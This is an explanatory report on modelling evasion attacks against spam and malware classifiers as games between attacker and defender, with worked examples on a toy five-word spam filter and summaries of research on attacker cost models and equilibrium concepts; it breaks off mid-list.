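# Evasion attacks on classifiers as a game between attacker and defender

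## How evading a classifier becomes a game

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input so that an already trained classifier labels it benign. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here malicious and benign, such as spam and ordinary mail, fraudulent and honest card payments, or malware and harmless files. Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors alter what they send until it gets through, and the people who run the classifiers change the classifiers in response. Since the early 2000s, researchers have modelled this exchange as a game, in the mathematical sense that each party's result depends on both parties' choices. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave an early formal treatment in *Adversarial Classification* and tested it on spam.

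### A filter that scores words

A hypothetical spam filter checks emails for five words. Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word appeared mostly in past spam and negative if it appeared mostly in ordinary mail.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| prize | +2.0 |
| free | +1.2 |
| click | +0.8 |
| thanks | −0.7 |
| meeting | −1.8 |

The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds in an email and subtracts 0.5 to get a score, f(x) = w·x + b. Here x lists the email's features, which are 1 for each word the email contains and 0 for each word it doesn't, w lists the words' weights, and b = −0.5. The filter flags an email if its score is positive and delivers it otherwise, so 0.5 is the threshold that the sum of the weights must exceed. A classifier with a score of this form is linear, which means that each word changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the email contains.

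"Click here for your free prize" scores 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the filter flags it. "Are you free for a meeting?" scores 1.2 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −1.1, and the filter lets it through.

The filter learns its weights from past emails labelled y = +1 for malicious and y = −1 for benign. Training looks for weights that make the total loss small, where the loss on each email measures how badly the filter does on it. A common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1 and grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. Both emails above have a hinge loss of zero. Training usually also adds a penalty on large weights, such as the sum of their absolute values or squares. This penalty, called regularisation, keeps the filter from relying heavily on a word that happened to appear in a few training emails.

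The spammer responds by writing "pr1ze", which people can read but which is not in the filter's vocabulary, and adding a line about a meeting. The score drops to 3.5 − 2.0 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the email gets through, with a hinge loss of 1.3. Training had fitted the old emails perfectly, but the spammer wrote this one with the filter in mind, which nobody had done with the old ones.

Real spammers did the same with naive Bayes filters, which estimate from word counts how likely an email is to be spam and treat the words as independent. These filters worked well at first. Then, as Dalvi and colleagues recount, spammers began inserting "non-spam" words and breaking up telltale ones with punctuation, and when the filters caught up, they switched to new tricks. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports in its review of earlier attacks that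 a fairly small number of well-chosen words can be enough to get spam past such a filter, and that spammers refine their messages by watching which ones get through.

Spammers still pad their emails, as they did against early filters. *Too salty to handle* reports on more than a year of monitoring, up to July 2025, by Cisco's security research group, Talos. It describes emails padded with irrelevant text that the recipient cannot see but a filter may read. The group found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Hidden content alone does not prove an attack, because the count included harmless uses such as tracking images and layouts for small screens.

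Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call retraining on new spam a weak solution, because spammers adapt quickly and each round requires people to label many fresh emails. Retraining can fail against malware too. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) found that a standard detector and one retrained once on evasive samples were both often vulnerable, with evasion rates as high as 90%. That figure comes from three malware families, one type of classifier and one attack tool, so it shows how badly a single round of retraining can fail, but not how often it does.

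### Evasion, poisoning and drift

Evasion is easy to confuse with poisoning, which takes place during training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) distinguishes the two by stage. A poisoner controls part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the training code, whereas an evader modifies the inputs to a finished model. A spammer who opens a thousand accounts and marks his own messages as "not spam" is poisoning the next filter, but when he writes "pr1ze" he is evading the present one. The rest of this report covers only evasion, though the two can overlap in practice, since a defender who retrains on incoming mail lets attackers write part of the training data.

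The other is drift, the ordinary change of data over time. People write about new products, shops redesign their newsletters, and a filter trained two years ago slowly gets worse. None of this depends on which filter is running. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three characteristics of adversarial drift. Only the malicious class changes; the change depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers learn about it before trying to evade it; and the change matters only if it makes that classifier perform worse.

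Most importantly, the spammers' changes depend on the classifier. Spammers add "meeting" to their emails because this filter gives that word a large negative weight, and they would have added "invoice" if it had carried the weight instead. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a learning method that only tracks drift lets the data change over time but does not let the change depend on the classifier. Such a method can adapt after spammers switch to "invoice", but it cannot predict that its own update will cause the switch. However, according to Sethi and Kantardzic, this dependence also gives the defender a degree of control over which changes can follow, because the defender chooses the filter.

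### Players, moves and payoffs

The game has two players. The defender, also called the learner, chooses the classifier's weights w. For each original malicious input xA, which he would send if there were no classifier, the attacker chooses what to send instead. He cannot change other people's benign mail.

Li and Vorobeychik take xA from the training data, treating each malicious example as the "ideal" input of a separate attacker. This is convenient but somewhat optimistic, because spam from last year may already have been altered to evade last year's filter.

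In Dalvi and colleagues' version, the defender gains from each correct label, loses from each mistake, and may incur a cost for measuring a feature. The attacker gains when a malicious input passes, loses when the classifier catches it, and incurs a cost for every change. The cost of changes, c, gives the defender a chance, because a spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Suppose that each change to the prize email costs 1 and that getting through is worth 2.5 more than being blocked. Three changes would cost more than the spammer could gain, so the spammer will make at most two and in effect has a budget, B, of 2.

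A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the best outcome, given the other player's choice. No single change gets the spammer's message past the five-word filter, and the only pair of changes that does is respelling "prize" and adding "meeting", so that pair is the spammer's best response. If no evasion were worth making, his best response would be to send xA unchanged.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A defender who assumes this prepares for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. This assumption can be too pessimistic. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) observe in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking ordinary mail.

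In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice first, and the other sees it before responding. The defender normally goes first because, as *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) argues, the filter is already in place when the spammer starts editing. The defender then looks for the filter weights that perform best after the spammer responds to them.

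A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, one for each player, where neither player can gain by changing only their own. It suits games where each player chooses without seeing the other's move. A game may have no Nash equilibrium, or several. Brückner and colleagues warn that if there are several and the players aim for different ones, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either player.

A defender needs this vocabulary to define the best filter, because each player's outcome depends on both players' moves. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) note in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that weights that are optimal whatever the attacker does are therefore not well defined. The defender must first make an assumption about how the attacker will act.

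### Two training losses

Written out, the difference between ordinary and adversarial training is small. Let ℓ be the loss on one email, R(w) the penalty on large weights and δ the strength of that penalty. Ordinary training minimises

L(w) = Σ (benign i) ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ (malicious i) ℓ(f(xᵢ), +1) + δ·R(w).

The adversarial loss replaces every malicious input with the attacker's response to the classifier:

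L_A(w) = Σ (benign i) ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ (malicious i) ℓ(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) + δ·R(w).

O(w, xᵢ) is the output of the attack routine, which papers call an oracle. The routine returns the attacker's exact or approximate best response to the classifier with weights w. The formula does not depend on how the routine works. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) allow the routine to solve an optimisation problem or to reproduce evasion behaviour recorded in experiments.

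To illustrate the effect of the replacement, we return to the five-word filter and the two emails above, one spam and one benign. We leave out the penalty and vary only the weight of "meeting". The spammer can make up to two changes.

| Weight of "meeting" | Spammer's best response | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | "pr1ze" and "meeting"; score −0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| −1.5 | "pr1ze" and "meeting"; score 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
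| −1.4 | sends the original; score 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training selects −1.8, which puts both emails on the correct side with room to spare. Of the three weights, −1.4 gives the lowest adversarial loss. At that weight, "meeting" lowers a score so little that the spammer's two best changes leave his email at 0.1, still flagged, and he gives up. However, the score of the honest question about a meeting rises to −0.7, which gives the defender a loss of 0.3 on that email.

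Just past −1.5, evasion requires more changes than the spammer will make, and the adversarial loss drops at once from 1.2 to 0.2. It then climbs slowly to 0.3 at −1.4, as the score of the benign email rises. The ordinary hinge loss of a linear filter has no such jumps. It is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so repeatedly stepping downhill leads to the bottom. With the adversarial loss, the downhill direction is misleading, because it is computed for the current spam, and the spammer will send different emails as soon as the weights change. The defender also has to run the attack routine on every malicious input just to evaluate the loss at one setting of w.

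A problem of this shape is a bilevel program, in which one constraint is that another player's problem has been solved. In Jurečková and colleagues' formulation of malware detection, the inner problem is the attacker's search for the most evasive file that still works, and the outer problem is training the detector. Brückner and Scheffer cite the result that bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them in a time that grows only moderately with their size. Looking for a Nash equilibrium instead does not always avoid this difficulty. With just five words, each either present or absent, there are 32 possible emails and 2³², about 4.3 billion, ways to label them. This rapid growth led Dalvi and colleagues to set the equilibrium aside and study one move by each player.

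The same difficulty arises wherever predictions change what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues gave it a general form in 2020, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out. They replace the single fixed distribution of data with a distribution map, a function that assigns to each model the data that will appear once somebody deploys it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes two ways to obtain such a map: deploy several models and record what happens, or assume a mathematical model of the reaction. Deploying a series of filters to see how spammers beat each one is slow, and each deployment causes some loss. The game uses the second method and derives the reaction from assumptions about the attacker's goals and constraints, so the resulting classifier is only as good as those assumptions.

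### The order of the work

The defender first specifies what the attacker would send if he had no classifier to evade, which changes he can make, what he loses by making them, and when he gives up. The defender then specifies who commits first, what each side can see, and how far their interests conflict. With this information, the defender can compute the attacker's response to any given classifier, though Li and Vorobeychik caution that an approximate attack routine may underestimate what real attackers will find. The next step is to train the classifier, either on the adversarial loss itself or on an easier substitute, for instance by adding attacks to the problem one at a time. Finally, the defender must test the finished classifier with fresh attacks, because emails that beat an earlier version were best responses to that version.

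## Describing the attacker: goals, costs and permitted changes

To predict how a spammer will respond to a filter, the defender has to assume what he wants, what each change costs him, which changes he can make and how much he knows about the filter. Changing any of these assumptions can reverse the prediction. The spammer with the prize email got past the five-word filter by respelling "prize" and adding "meeting". If he could only add words, he would fail, because adding both "thanks" and "meeting" would still leave the email with a score of 1.0.

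### What past spam reveals

Spammers do not tell the defender their goals, so Li and Vorobeychik infer them from emails the spammers have already sent, an approach economists call revealed preference. They treat each malicious email in the training data as one attacker's preferred email, xA. That attacker's behavior then depends only on xA and the classifier's weights.

This means the defender doesn't have to invent attackers. If half the spam in the training data offers prizes and half offers pills, the model contains both kinds of spammer in equal proportions, each trying to stay close to his own message.

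However, if last year's spammers had already altered their emails, the defender measures costs from the wrong starting point. In the model, "pr1ze" is then the word the spammers originally wanted, and changing it back to "prize" has a cost.

### Getting through, or looking harmless

Li and Vorobeychik give two models of what the attacker does with xA. In one, which generalises a model that Lowd and Meek published in 2005, he wants the cheapest change that gets him through:

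minimise c(x′, xA) over all x′ with f(x′) ≤ 0, subject to c(x′, xA) ≤ B.

Here x′ is the input the attacker sends instead of xA, and c and B are his cost and budget, as before. If no input within the budget evades the classifier, he sends xA unchanged. We can call this the budget model.

In the other, the trade-off model, he also cares how harmless his email looks:

minimise min(0, f(x′)) + c(x′, xA).

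The first term is zero as long as the filter flags the email, so the attacker gains nothing from a disguise that fails. Once the score is below zero, each further point he takes off it is worth one unit of cost to him. An attacker might want a score well below zero if, for instance, he expects the defender to tighten the filter soon. He has no fixed budget.

The prize email shows how much the two predictions can differ. Suppose each change costs 0.5 and B is 2. Each row below adds one change to those above it, starting with the change that lowers the score most.

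| Change added | Score | Total cost | Trade-off objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| respell "prize" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| add "meeting" | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| respell "free" | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| respell "click" | −2.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| add "thanks" | −3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The budget model predicts that the spammer makes two changes, because that is the lowest-cost way to bring the score below zero. The trade-off model predicts that he makes all five. If the cost of each change rises to 1, the budget model still predicts two changes, at a total cost of 2. The trade-off model then predicts that he sends his original email, because any set of changes would cost more than it gains.

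The right defence depends on which prediction holds. If the attacker stops at −0.3, the defender can easily catch them by changing the weights slightly, as happened when the weight of "meeting" went from −1.8 to −1.4. This is not easy if the attacker goes to −3.0, and the defender may then do better by raising the cost of changes.

The kink at zero makes the trade-off objective awkward to minimise, so Li and Vorobeychik replace it with f(x′) + c(x′, xA). If the resulting x′ would still be flagged, the attacker sends xA instead. They prove that whenever evasion is the attacker's best choice under the original objective, the replacement finds an equally good attack. When evasion is not worth its cost, the two can disagree. In the example with a cost of 1 per change, the replacement is smallest after three changes, at −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, and so predicts an evasion that the original objective rules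 out. A defender who trains with the replacement therefore prepares for a spammer who is somewhat more willing to evade than the trade-off model describes.

### Why counting changes is not enough

Lowd and Meek measured cost by adding up the differences between the two inputs:

c(x′, xA) = Σᵢ aᵢ·|x′ᵢ − xAᵢ|,

where aᵢ is how much feature i matters to the attacker. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features record which words are present, this simply counts the words added and removed.

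A count of changed words doesn't reflect that some words can replace others. Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) gives the examples of "money" and "cash", and of "clearance" and the misspelling "claerance". Outside email, the Unix commands "less", "more" and "cat" all display a file, so a detector that has learned to treat only one of them as a sign of a malicious script is easy to evade.

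Their alternative gives each feature i a group Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it, including i itself:

c(x′, xA) = Σᵢ min aᵢ·|x′ⱼ − xAᵢ|,

where the minimum runs over the features j in Fᵢ that the attacker changed. A group in which he changed nothing costs nothing.

Suppose that the five-word filter also includes the word "reward", with a weight of only +0.1 because few past spammers used it. Replacing "prize" with "reward" counts as two changes, one word removed and one added. Its substitution cost is 0, because the formula compares the "prize" that the spammer wanted with the "reward" that he now has and counts no loss. Adding "meeting" costs 1 and brings the score to 3.5 − 2.0 + 0.1 − 1.8 = −0.2. A spammer with a budget of 1 therefore gets through, but a defender who counts changes would conclude that the spammer needs a budget of at least 2 and will give up.

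The formula only covers substitutes in the filter's vocabulary. "Pr1ze" is not one of the five words in it, so replacing "prize" with "pr1ze" is treated as deleting "prize" and is assigned the full cost, although a human reader would see almost no change. A defender who wants the model to assign respellings a low cost has to add them to the vocabulary.

Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks on Enron emails and found that letting the attacker substitute equivalent words significantly lowered the cost of evasion. Larger groups of equivalent words lowered it further. A model that leaves out substitution therefore overestimates how many spammers lack the budget to evade the classifier.

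### The danger of reading only a few words

Substitution matters most for filters that use few words. Designers often discard features that do little to predict the label, because a classifier with many features can fit chance patterns in its training data. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik tested how this affects evasion. They ranked words by the difference between their frequency in spam and in ordinary mail, trained a classifier on the top n, and tested it against a simulated attacker. For the Enron emails, they varied n from 5 to 1,000 out of a pool of 3,000 words, and used 3,172 emails for training and 2,000 for testing in each of five splits of the data. They repeated this with four types of classifier: naive Bayes, a neural network and two kinds of support vector machine, which separates the classes by as wide a margin as it can.

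Without an attacker, the error typically stopped falling once the classifier used a certain number of words, and a designer would normally choose about that many. The best number was higher when there was an attacker, under either of the two costs. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error, and substitution could make this worse.

The five-word filter shows why. When the defender drops a word, the attacker no longer has to hide it. If the defender keeps only "prize" and "meeting", with the same weights and threshold, the prize email scores 1.5, and respelling "prize" alone gets it through. With all five words, the spammer needed two changes, because "free" and "click" still counted against him.

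As a simple remedy, Li and Vorobeychik suggest merging each group of equivalent words into one feature, which is present if any of the words is. Replacing "prize" with "reward" then doesn't change the score. They report that merging made classifiers significantly harder to evade. However, someone has to list the equivalents, and merging discards some evidence, because hardly anyone writes "pr1ze" except to get past a filter, so the respelling alone is a good reason for suspicion.

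### Keeping the message intact

Many newer classifiers take an embedding as input instead of a list of words. An embedding is a vector of numbers that a language model computes from the text, so the defender has no word groups to draw up. An attacker who can change this vector freely may end up with one that the classifier accepts but that no longer corresponds to meaningful text.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, limit how far he can move it. They require

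x′·xA / (‖x′‖·‖xA‖) ≥ s.

The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The defender sets the minimum similarity, s. The vectors come from Google's language model BERT, which gives texts with similar meanings similar directions.

They demonstrate the problem with a classifier trained on one legitimate email and one spam email, which reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Rewriting the spam as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." keeps the meaning and has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of meaningless letters has a similarity of only 0.735. The attacker in the model wants a low loss, which here means a low estimated probability of spam. The string has a loss of 0.443 and the rewritten email 0.869, so without a limit on similarity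 he would choose the string. A minimum similarity of 0.9 rules out the string but allows the rewritten email, which a real spammer might send.

Benfield and colleagues say that the rewritten email evades the classifier, but by their formula, with natural logarithms, a loss of 0.869 corresponds to a 58% probability of spam. That email would pass only if the filter's threshold were above 58%, rather than the usual 50%. The string, at 36%, would pass in either case, so the point about the attacker's preference still holds.

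A defender who has both the original and altered versions of some attacks can measure how similar they are and set s accordingly. Usually the defender has only the altered versions, so Benfield and colleagues suggest trying several values. They tested minimums of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on old spam and on fake product reviews, training on the oldest 2,000 items and testing on later years. The loosest minimum, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median performance because it gave the attacker in the model too much freedom, which produced training examples unlike anything that real attackers later sent.

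The number of malicious items the attacker could alter in training had a less consistent effect. Letting the attacker alter ten gave the best results in some test years and the worst in others.

Cosine similarity is still only a proxy for meaning. The final comparison required a similarity of at least 0.999, which would have excluded the rewritten email if its score were the same, though the score might differ because the experiments used longer embeddings. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, so the attacker can change it freely. And a vector that satisfies the constraint may not correspond to any email a person could write, a problem that also arises when defenders test against real files.

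### When the defender is unsure about the attacker

In the models so far, the defender knows the attacker's costs and goals, and in Li and Vorobeychik's 2018 models the attacker also knows the classifier, including its exact scores. In their 2014 model, he can learn about the classifier only by sending emails and seeing which ones arrive. Each try means sending a real batch, so he has a limited number of tries as well as a budget. If the best disguise he finds within those tries is too expensive, he sends the original.

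The defender's uncertainty about the attacker is harder to handle. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) object that game models usually assume common knowledge, where each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs. They consider this unrealistic in security. Adversarial risk analysis replaces this knowledge with probabilities. The defender chooses a range of plausible values for what the attacker gains by getting through, what he loses by being caught, what a change costs him, how much he likes risk, and how likely he thinks the filter is to flag a given email. A computer then draws one value from each range, works out the best attack for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times (1,000 in their main experiment). If 400 of the 1,000 simulated spammers add "meeting" to a certain email, the defender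 puts the probability of that change at 40%.

When an email x′ arrives, the defender considers every original that a spammer could have turned into it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the filter flags x′ when

P(spam) · Σₓ P(x → x′) · P(x | spam) > P(benign) · P(x′ | benign).

P(x → x′) is the probability that a spammer who wanted to send x sends x′ instead, P(x | spam) is how common x is among unaltered spam, and P(x′ | benign) is how common x′ is in ordinary mail.

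For instance, suppose that spam and ordinary mail are equally common, and an email arrives containing both "prize" and "meeting". Both words appear in 0.3% of ordinary mail and 0.1% of unaltered spam, so an ordinary filter delivers the email. But 5% of unaltered spam contains "prize" without "meeting", and in the simulation the sender of such an email adds "meeting" with probability 40%, which adds 2% to the share of spam containing both words. If senders who start with both words leave them unchanged, that share rises to 2.1%, compared with 0.3% of ordinary mail, so a filter that accounts for these changes flags the email.

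Naveiro and colleagues tested this on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with spammers who could add one word. Their filter labelled about 92% of the emails correctly, against 76% for naive Bayes. When spammers could add two words, a faster approximate version of the filter labelled 90% correctly on the same collection, against 72% for naive Bayes. On two other collections it labelled 82% and 96% correctly, against 53% and 80% for naive Bayes, which missed every spam email in both.

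Their filter even did better on altered mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail, mainly because it blocked fewer honest emails. Changes were easy to make, so the defender thought a spammer was very unlikely to leave his email unaltered, and that an email that looked like unaltered spam was therefore probably honest. This worked because the simulated spammers did adapt. The filter would be too lenient towards a spammer who changed nothing.

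They also tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker's estimate of his chances of being caught. When the error was small, a game model with one fixed estimate did as well as adversarial risk analysis with a narrow range, and a needlessly wide range did worse. When the error was large, the model with the fixed estimate lost accuracy, while the filter that allowed for a range stayed above 87% accuracy in every variant. This supports allowing for uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs, but it is weaker evidence about mistakes over his costs or the changes he can make, which the robustness test did not vary.

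Another difficulty with the method is that the attacker's beliefs about the filter depend on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues advise stopping at the point where the defender has no more information and using a deliberately vague distribution there.

### Attackers who misjudge their chances

All these models assume that the attacker makes the best choice he can, given what he believes. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The paper covers strategic classification, a wider field that includes people who adjust a loan application to get it approved, and cites 2025 user studies as evidence that people's adjustments differ substantially from what a rational model predicts.

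They turn to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. It says that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against what they expected, and overrate small probabilities while underrating large ones. In the notation used here, the attacker chooses the x′ that maximises

w(p)·(1 − r)^α − κ·w(1 − p)·r^β − κ·λ·c(x′, xA)^β.

Here p is the chance that x′ gets through, and r, between 0 and 1, is how confident the attacker already was. A confident attacker gains little from success and feels failure strongly. The number κ, greater than 1, is the extra weight given to losses, and λ sets the importance of cost. The exponents α and β, at most 1, make each additional unit of gain or loss matter less than the one before.

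The function w distorts probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.7, the value used in most of the experiments, a 5% chance feels like about 11% and an 80% chance feels like about 68%.

The extra weight on losses can by itself change what the spammer does. In the earlier example, with a gain of 2.5 and a cost of 1 per change, he was willing to make the two changes he needed. Lv and colleagues set the weight on losses, κ, to 2.25. With that weight, two changes feel like a cost of 4.5, which is more than his gain. He would accept the cost of one change, but one is not enough to get him through, so he sends the original.

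One study compared a classifier trained against rational attackers with one trained against attackers who have the biases described by prospect theory. On a spam dataset, the first classifier was right 83.9% of the time against rational attackers and 78.4% against biased ones. The second was right 82.9% of the time against rational attackers and 89.3% against biased ones. The biased attackers were simulated with the same kinds of bias the second classifier was trained on, so its advantage shows how much a correct model of the attacker helps, but not whether real spammers behave this way. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because a person filling in one loan application may be swayed by fear of rejection, while a spammer who sends millions of emails can see from the results what works.

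Finding out requires watching attackers. Lv and colleagues can estimate the numbers in their formula from pairs of original and altered inputs. A defender could use the same pairs to set the minimum similarity directly. Experiments in which people try to get emails past a filter can record both the original and altered versions. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik brought this method to the problem in 2016.

### Too weak or too strong

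Lv and colleagues distinguish two errors in modelling the attacker, under-defence and over-defence. In under-defence, the modelled attacker is too weak, so real attackers can get malicious inputs through with changes the defender had ruled out. In over-defence, the modelled attacker is too strong, and the classifier becomes less accurate on legitimate inputs because the defender is guarding against attacks that never come.

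The earlier filter, which gives "meeting" a weight of −1.4 and stops a spammer who makes at most two changes, can fail in both ways. If the spammer makes a third change by respelling "free", his score drops to −1.1 and the filter delivers his email, with a hinge loss of 2.1. If he changes nothing, the original weight of −1.8 would also have caught him, so the defender gains nothing by accepting a loss of 0.3 on a legitimate email asking about a meeting.

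If the attacker model is too weak, the deployed filter misses spam containing changes that were treated in the model as impossible or too costly. If the attacker model is too strong, the filter sends legitimate mail to the spam folder, and the predicted attacks look nothing like incoming mail. They may be strings of meaningless letters, for example. The defender can check for such unrealistic attacks before deployment by reading the simulated attacker's messages.

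## Choosing who moves first and what each side wants

Even after we describe the attacker, the best filter still depends on whether the spammer sees its weights before he writes his message, and on whether he wants to make money or hurt the defender.

A reduced version of the prize example shows how much this matters. The defender sets the weight of "meeting" to either −1.8 or −1.4. The spammer either sends the prize email unchanged or disguises it with "pr1ze" and "meeting". As before, he gains 2.5 if the email gets through and loses 1 for each change. In the table, the defender's loss is the total hinge loss on the spam and the honest email about a meeting. The spammer's profit is zero if the filter blocks his original email.

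| Weight of "meeting" | Spammer sends the original | Spammer sends the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | loss 0, profit 0 | loss 1.3, profit 0.5 |
| −1.4 | loss 0.3, profit 0 | loss 1.2, profit −2 |

### Four sets of rules

In the worst-case game, which is zero-sum, the spammer does whatever hurts the defender most, regardless of his own profit. The defender compares the larger loss in each row, 1.3 and 1.2, picks −1.4 and expects to lose 1.2. With these aims, the order of moves doesn't matter here, because the spammer does the most damage with the disguise and the defender's best answer to it is −1.4.

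Now suppose the spammer wants profit and the defender commits first. If the spammer sees a weight of −1.8, he sends the disguise and the defender loses 1.3. If he sees −1.4, the disguise would only cost him money, so he sends the original and the defender loses 0.3. The defender again picks −1.4, but expects to lose 0.3 instead of 1.2.

If both players choose at the same time, one of them would always do better by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium unless they may choose at random. If the defender chooses −1.8, the spammer prefers the disguise, but the defender then prefers −1.4. If the defender chooses −1.4, the spammer prefers the original, but the defender then prefers −1.8.

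If each side keeps responding to the other's last move, this cycle repeats forever. The defender's loss runs through 1.3, 1.2, 0.3 and 0, which averages 0.7, more than twice the loss from committing to −1.4. Commitment helps because the defender keeps the weight at −1.4 even after the spammer stops using the disguise, when −1.8 would fit the mail better.

### Which rules fit which contest

The worst case suits a defender who can list the changes an attacker might make but knows little about his aims. The defender solves

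min over w of max over x′ of L(w, x′),

where L is the defender's loss and x′ ranges over the permitted inputs.

Having the defender commit first makes sense when the attacker can find out everything about the classifier before acting. Brückner and Scheffer based their 2011 game on this assumption. Brückner and colleagues later called it a pessimistic approximation in most cases, because neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full descriptions of their defences. It is more realistic for a malware author who can run the victim's virus scanner on his own computer and keep editing his file until it passes.

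Simultaneous choice fits when neither side can see what the other has chosen, for example when a spammer writes a campaign's template while the provider trains its next filter. The spammer needs to know less about the filter than in the defender-first game. But the defender needs to know far more about the spammer than in the worst-case game, because Brückner and colleagues assume that both players know each other's cost functions and options and that each minimises its own cost.

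The last form fits a provider who can collect altered mail, label it and update the filter. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) models this contest as a series of separate games rather than as a repeated game, in which a player may accept a loss now for a larger gain in a later round. He argues that spammers, who rent networks of hijacked computers, want each campaign to pay for itself, and that a provider cannot let a filter fail now in the hope of a better one later.

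This argument is more convincing for spammers than for defenders. A defender who stays at −1.4 while the spam is unaltered accepts a loss of 0.3 to avoid one of 1.3 in the next round, and the argument rules out that kind of patience.

Brückner also treats all senders as a single player, although thousands of people send spam. He justifies this by saying that the senders don't compete with each other, since they all want their mail delivered.

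In a variant by Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla, the attacker moves first and the defender trains the classifier in response. Brückner studies a similar case, in which the defender sees the new, unlabeled emails before building the filter. This order makes sense if the defender can wait, as when sorting a batch of mail that has already arrived. It does not describe evasion, in which the filter is already running when the attacker acts.

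### When several responses suit the attacker equally

A defender who commits first has to predict the spammer's response, but the spammer sometimes has more than one best response. Suppose that getting through is worth 2 to him instead of 2.5. Against a weight of −1.8, the disguise then earns him 2 − 2 = 0, the same as sending the original. He has no reason to prefer either message, but the defender's outcome depends on which one he sends.

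| Weight of "meeting" | Spammer's best responses | Loss, optimistic | Loss, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | original (loss 0) or disguise (loss 1.3) | 0 | 1.3 |
| −1.4 | original (loss 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The optimistic convention assumes that the attacker picks the response that is best for the defender, and the pessimistic convention assumes that he picks the worst. If S(w) is the set of his best responses to the weights w, the two problems are

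optimistic: min over w of min over x′ in S(w) of L(w, x′),

pessimistic: min over w of max over x′ in S(w) of L(w, x′).

An optimistic defender chooses −1.8 and a pessimistic one −1.4. The pessimistic assumption is much milder than that of the worst-case game, because the attacker still pursues his own profit and harms the defender only when doing so doesn't reduce that profit. The defender's expected loss at −1.4 is therefore 0.3 rather than 1.2.

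A spammer has no reason to break ties in the defender's favour, and the optimistic choice is also fragile. If getting through is worth 2.01 instead of 2, he strictly prefers the disguise, and the loss at −1.8 rises from 0 to 1.3. The loss from the pessimistic choice stays at 0.3. Benfield and colleagues use the pessimistic convention for this kind of attacker.

The convention is easy to overlook because it can be built into a definition or a piece of software. Brückner defines a solution of the defender-first game as a pair of choices that minimises the leader's cost, provided the follower's choice is a best response, which amounts to the optimistic convention. The program presented in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) lets users write a bilevel problem in a few lines and solve it approximately, and it also assumes an optimistic leader. A defender who entered a spam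 problem into it would get a filter that relies on the spammer breaking ties in the defender's favour.

Ties between the attacker's best responses are common if the penalty for an attack is the number of changed words, because all evasions with two changes then carry the same penalty. Ties disappear if the penalty grows with the square of the distance moved and the attacker's loss is convex, as in the models of Brückner and colleagues, because the attacker's objective then has only one minimum for any given filter. In a zero-sum game, ties don't affect the defender, because all of the attacker's best responses give the defender the same loss.

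### When simultaneous choice has one answer

The reduced prize game has no equilibrium, so a defender in a simultaneous game needs to know when there is one, and whether there is only one. Brückner and colleagues answer this for games in which each player minimises an average loss plus a penalty. In their version of logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on a smooth relative of the hinge loss, the two objectives are

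defender: (1/n)·Σ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + (δ/2)·‖w‖²,

senders: (1/n)·Σ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), −1) + (ρ/2n)·Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

with ℓ(f, y) = log(1 + e^(−y·f)). There are n emails, xᵢ is an email before the change and x′ᵢ after it, and ρ sets how expensive changes are. The senders want every email to look benign, whatever its true label. They are not exact opponents of the defender, because both sides want honest mail to arrive.

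At least one equilibrium exists if three conditions hold:

- Each player's loss is a convex and smooth function of the score (technically, twice continuously differentiable).
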